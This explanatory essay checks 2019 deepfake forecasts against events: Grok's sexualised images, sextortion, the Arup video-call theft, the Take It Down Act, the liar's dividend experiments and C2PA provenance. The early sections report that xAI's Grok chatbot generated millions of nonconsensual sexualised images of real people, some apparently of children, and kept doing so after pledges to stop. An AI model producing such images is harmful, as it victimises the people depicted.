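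The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted on X and scaled up the result. The *New York Times* used a stricter method over nine days and counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

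The figure for children therefore comes from about 100 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports it as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, a stronger claim than the method supports. The center counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as nudes, and it didn't check the users' requests, so some images may have shown invented people or consenting users. But it also couldn't see anything that people made privately in Grok's own app. The true number of victims is unknown, but even a small fraction of these totals, produced in less than two weeks, would be far more than Deeptrace's whole census.

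Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that X had sent the European Union three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok in any of them. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks in January 2026, and X announced that it would stop the chatbot from putting real people into revealing clothes. But The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok still sexualised people after the user said those people hadn't consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-made material was still on the platform.

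The British regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January. By mid-October it had only reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law. The European Commission was also still investigating X in early December, almost a year after the images appeared, and had not reached a decision.

### Blackmail, fraud and sabotage

The prediction that deepfakes would be used for blackmail came true. In 2023 the FBI warned that criminals were turning ordinary photographs from social media into sexual fakes and demanding money from the people in them. Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old in Kentucky, died by suicide in February 2025 after blackmailers demanded $3,000 over an AI-generated nude picture. Chesney and Citron stressed the danger to women, but most known victims of sexual blackmail for money are teenage boys.

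The use of deepfakes in fake kidnappings is harder to confirm. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a Senate committee in 2023 that a caller had demanded a ransom while a voice just like her daughter's sobbed in the background. Her daughter was safe. Nobody has established that the caller used AI, and callers ran this scam with human actors long before voice cloning. In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were altering photographs to use as proof that they held a hostage, so the method Chesney and Citron described seems to be in use.

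The best-known corporate theft happened in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance worker got a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The worker suspected a scam until the officer and several colleagues seemed to appear on a video call. The worker then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake and that the thieves had apparently prepared the video in advance from public footage.

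*Deep Fakes* predicted that criminals would steal identities for money, but its business examples are mostly about embarrassment, such as a fake video of a rival's chief executive buying drugs just before a merger. The thieves who targeted Arup had to convince only one employee, not the public, for the length of a call. That is much easier than fooling an electorate, and more profitable.

One case closely matches Chesney and Citron's prediction that deepfakes would be used to sabotage people. In January 2024 a recording spread in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Eiswert received threats, went on leave and later moved to another school. Police concluded that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made the recording with AI after Eiswert began looking into Darien's use of school money. In 2025,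 without admitting guilt, Darien accepted a conviction for disrupting school operations and a four-month jail sentence. Investigators exposed the fake within about three months, but that didn't restore Eiswert's position, a problem Chesney and Citron had warned about in their Lawfare post.

The best official figures on losses are in the FBI's report on internet crime in 2025. It lists about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $900 million, or about 4% of the roughly $21 billion that people reported losing to internet crime of all kinds. The AI figure overstates deepfake losses by including scams that used chatbots to write messages, but it also omits victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic or who told nobody. Deepfake fraud is expensive, but most online fraud still seems to work without deepfakes, or at least without the victim noticing them.

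### The Take It Down Act

Chesney and Citron opposed a general ban on deepfakes. They thought a ban would raise First Amendment problems, deter parody, art and teaching, and tempt officials to prosecute their critics. They thought narrow laws against particular harms were more likely to succeed. Congress has so far done roughly what they recommended.

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, describe its main crime as "knowingly publishing" nonconsensual intimate images, real or synthetic. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish is also a crime. A synthetic image counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real one. For adult victims, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause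 it. The Act doesn't punish someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it.

It also requires platforms to take down an intimate image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, and a platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide. The duty covers most websites and apps that host users' posts. One case behind the law was that of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. A classmate spread fake nudes of Berry in 2023, and they stayed on Snapchat for months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

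The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports that the agency sent reminders shortly before then to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. The FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them, and in September its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed victims there. The agency doesn't seem to have sued anyone under the Act yet.

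*Deep Fakes* described the FTC's potential role as "quite limited", partly because of Section 230 and partly because fake news isn't a product for sale. That was a fair reading of the law in 2019, but Congress has since changed it, and the FTC is now the main federal enforcer against platforms.

Chesney and Citron also wrote that "only the most extreme cases" would attract the attention of the police. The first conviction under the Act fits that prediction. In April 2026 James Strahler, an Ohio man who had harassed several women with real and AI-made sexual images, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, as well as to cyberstalking and charges involving obscene images of children. In the British police survey, only about half of the people who had appeared in an intimate deepfake had reported it. Cases with many victims at one school do sometimes lead to charges, as in Almendralejo,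 so the prediction seems broadly right but a little too pessimistic. A proper test would compare the number of complaints with the number of prosecutions, but no national count of complaints seems to exist.

### Does fast removal threaten free speech?

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline. A platform that leaves up an image after a valid request risks a penalty, while the Act protects it from lawsuits if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The safest policy is therefore to remove whatever anyone complains about. In a speech to Congress in March 2025, Trump said he would use the law for himself too, because he believed nobody got treated worse online. American copyright law has a similar system but lets people sue over knowingly false complaints, which the Take It Down Act does not.

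Chesney and Citron foresaw this problem, warning in *Foreign Affairs* that making platforms liable could lead to "excessive censorship" and protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford moderators. *Deep Fakes* repeats an observation from an earlier article by Citron and Benjamin Wittes that the biggest networks can't plausibly answer complaints "within a day or two", but Congress later gave them two days to do so.

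The case for fast removal is also strong. Copies spread within hours, and a victim who wins in court a year later gets little from it. A nude image of a private person also has far less political value than a contested news clip, so removing one by mistake usually does less harm. The main open question is how often platforms make such mistakes, and the Act doesn't require them to publish figures. Chesney and Citron had wanted that kind of data as part of any reform.

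The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group of which Citron is vice president, welcomed the new criminal offence in 2025 but criticised the removal rule as easy to misuse and likely to disappoint victims. Citron's fullest recent proposal, the 2023 law review article *How to Fix Section 230*, would deny Section 230 immunity to sites that deliberately encourage intimate abuse or leave it up, and would require other platforms to take reasonable steps against such abuse and cyberstalking. The 2019 version was broader, requiring platforms to take reasonable steps against illegal uses in general.

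### Section 230 and the right to sue

Congress has not adopted either version. The Take It Down Act leaves Section 230 unchanged and gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores them. The Deepfake Liability Act, a House bill from December 2025, resembles Citron's idea because it would make platforms' immunity depend on a reasonable process for handling cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes. A Senate bill from the same month would repeal Section 230 after two years. Neither bill appears to have passed.

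The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes seek at least $150,000 in court from the people who make or share them. The Senate passed it without opposition in July 2024 and again in January 2026, during the Grok scandal. The House let the first bill expire, and the second doesn't seem to have become law. If it did, victims would still face the obstacles that *Deep Fakes* lists, including defendants who are anonymous or have no money, and the publicity of a lawsuit.

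xAI's chatbot, Grok, has made part of the Section 230 debate look dated. Chesney and Citron thought of platforms as hosts of their users' posts, and Section 230 protects platforms only for what users post. When a company's own chatbot produces a picture, the company has a much weaker claim that somebody else made it. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued xAI, and Harrison Dupré writes that abusers had used school photographs in one teenager's case.

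On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon also sued Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. *Deep Fakes* had mentioned such laws as a possible tool for state attorneys general, mostly against false advertising. Both states allege that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon argues that offering the product with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). The attorneys general say Grok's output victimised millions of people (The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

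xAI, now a part of SpaceX under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" and told Rankin's news agency, the Associated Press, that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections. In July it even sued one of its users over sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. That user may well deserve it, but one lawsuit does little about a product that made such images for anyone who asked.

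### Bans on the tools

Some governments have gone further and banned the software, but the Take It Down Act doesn't ban it. When the FTC warned 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools, it objected that they gave victims no way to request removal, not that they sold the tools.

Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the company or the apps but argues that the law is clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad. Chesney and Citron expected broad bans to face much the same problem, though they had in mind bans on deepfakes in general. A carefully written ban on a tool with almost no legitimate use might do better in court.

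The European Union, which has no First Amendment, moved faster. Its ban on AI nudification apps, an addition to the AI Act, took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers selling or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). General-purpose products must have adequate safeguards before they go on sale (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026), so the rule could reach a chatbot like Grok as well as a specialised app.

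NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too soon to judge whether the ban works. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new law, since existing rules already required X to assess and reduce these risks, and regulators had not yet penalised it for failing to do so with Grok.

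## Can liars now dismiss real recordings as fake?

Chesney and Citron's most original forecast, the liar's dividend, is that someone caught on a real video can call it a deepfake, and if enough of the audience is unsure, the accusation against them loses its force. *Deep Fakes* also describes a riskier version, in which the liar makes a fake that seems to contradict the accusation.

Chesney and Citron also claimed that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, so warnings like theirs would help liars too.

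*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a calculation. Suppose a viewer believes that a share *p* of recordings are fake, and a detector flags a share *s* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine ones. If a recording passes the detector, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is genuine:

(1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)]

The liar's dividend is one minus this number. With a detector that catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine recordings, about as good as the best model in Yu and colleagues' test, the dividend is about 2% for a viewer who thinks one recording in 20 is fake. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports Hany Farid's estimate that half of the widely viewed content online is fake. If the viewer applies this estimate to recordings, the dividend rises to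 29%, whether or not the estimate is right.

Real audiences don't calculate like this, and doubt alone doesn't get anyone out of trouble. People certainly call genuine recordings fake, but it is less clear whether audiences believe them. It is even harder to show that a denial let someone escape the consequences.

### Do false denials win support?

For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some watched a short video of the remark and others read about it. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story or video false. One version played on general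 uncertainty about what is true, and another blamed political opponents. A control group saw no response.

Both versions raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in writing, by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations across the experiments (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response declined to support the politician. A denial cut this to between 32% and 34%. Support rose slightly even among people who backed the other party.

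The denials mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues tested both versions in 2021 and 2022, and the only gain in the four tests came in 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%, so the result might be the growing liar's dividend that Chesney and Citron predicted. But the 2022 test took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and it used a different pool of participants.

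The clearest result is therefore about written stories, which politicians could call false long before deepfakes. Only one experiment compared alleging misinformation with simply denying the story, and the allegation did not work significantly better. Chesney and Citron's forecast was about recordings, and it had little experimental support in 2022.

A German experiment suggests the opposite. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, mostly students, a genuine video of one of two American state legislators slurring through a speech. Participants imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Some then read a statement calling the video a deepfake, and others read an apology. Participants rated the two legislators' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim,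 and both at about 3.0 after the apology.

Some of that gap probably comes from the harm done by apologising, since an apology confirms the scandal. The study had no group that saw no response, so it couldn't measure that harm separately. The researchers estimated that only about a sixth of the benefit came from people becoming more inclined to think the video was fake. Participants were also unsure to begin with. On a scale where 1 meant "not manipulated" and 4 meant "undecided", they rated one of the genuine videos 4.1 even after reading an apology for what it showed.

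Grohmann and colleagues' early 2024 experiment and the American experiments all predate generators that can produce a lifelike talking person, with matching sound, from a typed description. If people rejected denials in 2021 because they thought video was too hard to fake, they have less reason to do so now. The liar's dividend for video has probably grown, but researchers would have to repeat the American experiments with a current audience to find out.

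### Do warnings make people doubt real videos?

The claim about education has more direct support. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports experiments from 2020 that placed a warning above some political videos. The warning said that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. In one experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Some saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake of it. In another, 1,925 people watched a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect abortion rights.

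The warning raised the share of viewers who recognised the deepfake from 24% to 35%, but Ternovski and colleagues found that it also made people more likely to think the real videos were fake. It did not help them tell real videos from fake ones. Those who saw the warning also became less sure of what Romney's position had been.

A warning above a video probably affects people more than a news story they read last month. Its content also matters. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short tips about specific visual flaws helped people spot fake images without making them trust real ones less. Unlike a vague warning, which gives people a reason to doubt everything, a good tip also gives them a reason to accept images without those flaws. However, such tips go out of date as generators stop making those mistakes.

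Chesney and Citron seem to have been right about the kind of education the public mostly gets, but not about education in general. When Ternovski and colleagues searched five popular American news sites in 2021, more than 60% of the articles mentioning deepfakes also used words such as "threat" or "danger".

*Deep Fakes* also predicted that deepfakes would give partisans an excuse to reject unwelcome evidence. Barari and colleagues found something similar in experiments, where participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

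### What happened when people tried it?

Courts have not been very receptive to this defense so far. In 2023 the family of Walter Huang, who had died in a crash while using Tesla's Autopilot, wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were real, arguing that Musk, like many public figures, was often the subject of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker called this position "deeply troubling", because it would let famous people say what they liked in public and disown it later. She tentatively ordered Musk to testify for up to three hours. Tesla settled the case in April 2024, just before trial.

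The encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend* lists a similar argument from the lawyer for Guy Reffitt, whom prosecutors accused of bringing a handgun to the US Capitol during the riot of January 6, 2021. The lawyer suggested that some of the evidence might be AI-generated, but a jury convicted Reffitt on all counts in 2022.

A denial can be useful in court even if the judge doesn't believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, points out that a denial can delay a trial, force an expensive dispute between experts and give the accused's supporters a claim to repeat in public. Chesney and Citron focused on whether a denial would persuade its audience and said less about these other effects.

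The most famous denial in politics came in August 2024, when Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph taken at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and many had their own pictures and videos, so journalists quickly refuted the claim. Trump won the election, but there is no sign that this claim helped. The claim also wasn't quite an example of the liar's dividend, since the photograph showed a rival's success rather than Trump's own misconduct.

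Trump came closer in September 2025, when a reporter asked him about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. He said it was probably AI, although White House staff had already explained it as maintenance work. He then described the strategy, perhaps as a joke: "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

Two politicians outside the United States dismissed recordings of themselves as fake and fared badly. One was Palanivel Thiagarajan, the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, who in 2023 disowned leaked recordings in which he seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World thought one recording was authentic and could not tell whether the other was. Within weeks he lost the finance ministry and moved to a less powerful one.

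In Sudan that July, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two other political figures, which investigators found to be genuine. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement and found that only two accepted his claim. The most common objection was that AI could not imitate the inside jokes, the local slang and the way the speakers talked over one another. That objection was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now. Other replies cited Ardol's reputation. The most-liked replies are not a representative sample of the Sudanese public, but they suggest that people relied more on their opinion of Ardol than on the recording itself.

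One denial that many people did believe came from a Pennsylvania suburb. In 2021 police accused a woman of making a deepfake of a teenage cheerleader vaping to get the girl thrown off her squad, and the story was reported around the world. Ternovski and colleagues recount that forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and that the officer who made the arrest had relied on his "naked eye". Prosecutors dropped the deepfake allegation. The mistaken claim did the most harm to the woman accused of the forgery, a kind of harm that *Deep Fakes* doesn't discuss.

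Sometimes the public rejects a genuine recording even though the person in it wants it believed. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted what the *New York Times* called a "proof of life" video amid doubts about whether footage of him was real. The Greek journalist Vlachakis (2026), in *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), includes him among those whose genuine videos people have dismissed as AI. Netanyahu gained nothing from the doubt and had to work to dispel it.

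Denials can also be too vague to check. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the French president accused foreign leaders in October 2026 of spreading AI-generated images of riots in France, but did not identify the images. Some may well have been fake, but a general accusation also casts doubt on the genuine ones, and nobody can refute it by examining a particular file.

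These cases contain no clear example of a guilty person who escaped consequences by calling a real recording a deepfake. But a list of known cases would miss the most successful liars, because people would still believe their recordings were fake. Schiff and colleagues mention alleged sex videos of politicians in Malaysia and Brazil whose authenticity remained disputed. In cases like those, outsiders can't tell whether the politician lied about a real video or was slandered with a fake one.

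### Has trust collapsed?

Chesney and Citron expected damage beyond individual scandals. They wrote that deepfakes would erode trust in institutions and that news organisations might hesitate to report real, disturbing events for fear of being fooled.

John Twomey and colleagues looked for signs of this in a 2023 study of 1,231 tweets about deepfakes from the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In many of the tweets, people doubted real footage without good reason, and some used "deepfake" as a general insult for media they disliked. A few promoted conspiracy theories that hardly anything from the war was real. But the sample included only tweets about deepfakes, so the study shows that this reaction exists, not how common it is.

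General trust in the media is a poor measure of the effect. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2016, before the word "deepfake" existed. It was 45% in 2018 and 28% in 2025. Deepfakes may have contributed to the latest fall, but so might partisanship, the pandemic and years of politicians dismissing coverage as "fake news". *Deep Fakes* described the dividend as in line with this older trend. In the experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that a single false denial did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found no significant drop compared with an apology. Neither experiment measured the effect of hearing such denials for years.

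The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that the more catastrophic predictions are mistaken about why people trust recordings. In his view, trust has always depended partly on social norms about how people make, edit and share recordings, and on penalties for breaking those norms, as well as on the difficulty of faking. Photographers have manipulated pictures since the nineteenth century without destroying photography as a source of knowledge. He does not deny that deepfakes do harm, but he thinks the underlying problems are social and that technical fixes get too much attention.

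The outcomes above mostly support him. Trump's accusation about the Harris photograph failed because many independent people had recorded the same scene, and the judge in the Tesla case didn't need a detector to see what was wrong with the argument. His case is weaker for a single recording from an anonymous source, such as a leaked phone call or a clip from a closed war zone. The norms give little protection there, and the credibility of such recordings depended more on how hard they were to fake.

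Journalists report more difficulty with such footage. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *When seeing is no longer believing*, describes investigators who find visual verification harder because AI can alter small details in real photographs, but also because they have less access to footage and their costs are rising. This only partly fits the prediction about journalism. Harder verification might delay stories or stop them from appearing, but showing this would require records of what newsrooms held back, which outsiders rarely see.

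### Signed recordings

One remedy is to prove that real recordings are real. Chesney and Citron doubted that industry would agree on a common standard for doing so. *Deep Fakes* added that such systems would be of limited use until one became ubiquitous and the dominant platforms adopted it, perhaps even requiring it for posts.

Chesney and Citron were too pessimistic about a standard for authenticating recordings. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, and Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI later joined. Under its standard, a camera computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture and signs it with a secret key. Editing software can add a signed note of each change. Anyone can check the signatures, and if someone alters the picture without recording the change, the fingerprint no longer matches. Leica, Sony, Nikon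 and Canon have put the system in some of their cameras, and Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches these signed records to every photograph its camera app takes.

Chesney and Citron's doubts about adoption have held up better. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this. One test can't show how often credentials survive uploading, and platforms may have improved since. In April 2026 The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* quoted Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, who was still urging campaigns to "invest heavily" in marking their authentic material.

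The law may now bring provenance data into wide use, which the market hasn't done. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to show users the provenance data in posted files and will forbid the platforms from knowingly stripping it. Camera and phone makers will have to offer such data from 2028. These rules go further than Chesney and Citron expected from industry alone, but they fall short of the mandatory use that *Deep Fakes* described, since people can still post unsigned files.

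Signatures can also fail. In 2025 Nikon suspended its service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could be tricked into signing a picture it hadn't taken. Even if signatures never failed, the lack of one would become suspicious once most genuine recordings were signed, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains. In the earlier example of one fake in 20, the dividend on an unsigned recording would rise from 2% to about 18% if nine in ten genuine recordings were signed. Politicians could no longer disown signed footage, but it would become easier to dismiss a witness who filmed a beating on an old phone, or who removed the signature to avoid reprisals.

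### Alibi services

Chesney and Citron also expected people to buy alibi services, which would record clients' lives so that they could disprove fakes. *Deep Fakes* makes this prediction more firmly than the *Foreign Affairs* essay: "We predict the development of a profitable new service". The company would keep the recordings in a log that nobody could alter and, when a fake appeared, send the proof to the platforms. Politicians and celebrities would be the natural customers, and some employers would require the service for their staff.

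Certified alibis have not become a familiar product in the way that identity-theft protection has, though parts of the idea exist separately. Small wearable devices record and transcribe their owners' conversations all day, and Amazon and Meta each bought a company that makes them in 2025. But their makers sell them as memory aids, not as proof against forgery. Police body cameras create an official record, but they were already spreading when Chesney and Citron wrote. Other companies search the web for fakes of their clients and ask platforms to remove them. That fits the broader forecast that businesses would sell protection from deepfakes, but it doesn't require anyone to record their life.

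The main reason may be that an alibi doesn't help with the most common harms. A fake nude humiliates its victim even when everyone knows it is fake, and a company that has wired money to thieves gains nothing from proof that its finance chief was elsewhere. The service would have been most useful to someone like Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal, who waited about three months for investigators to expose a fake recording. But hardly anyone expects to be in that position, and few people would record every conversation at work just in case.

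Chesney and Citron hoped that society would think carefully before accepting services that record people's lives. They cited the legal scholar Scott Peppet's warning that as more people voluntarily give up their privacy, those who refuse begin to seem to have something to hide. For now, unsigned files attract more suspicion than people who decline to record their lives.
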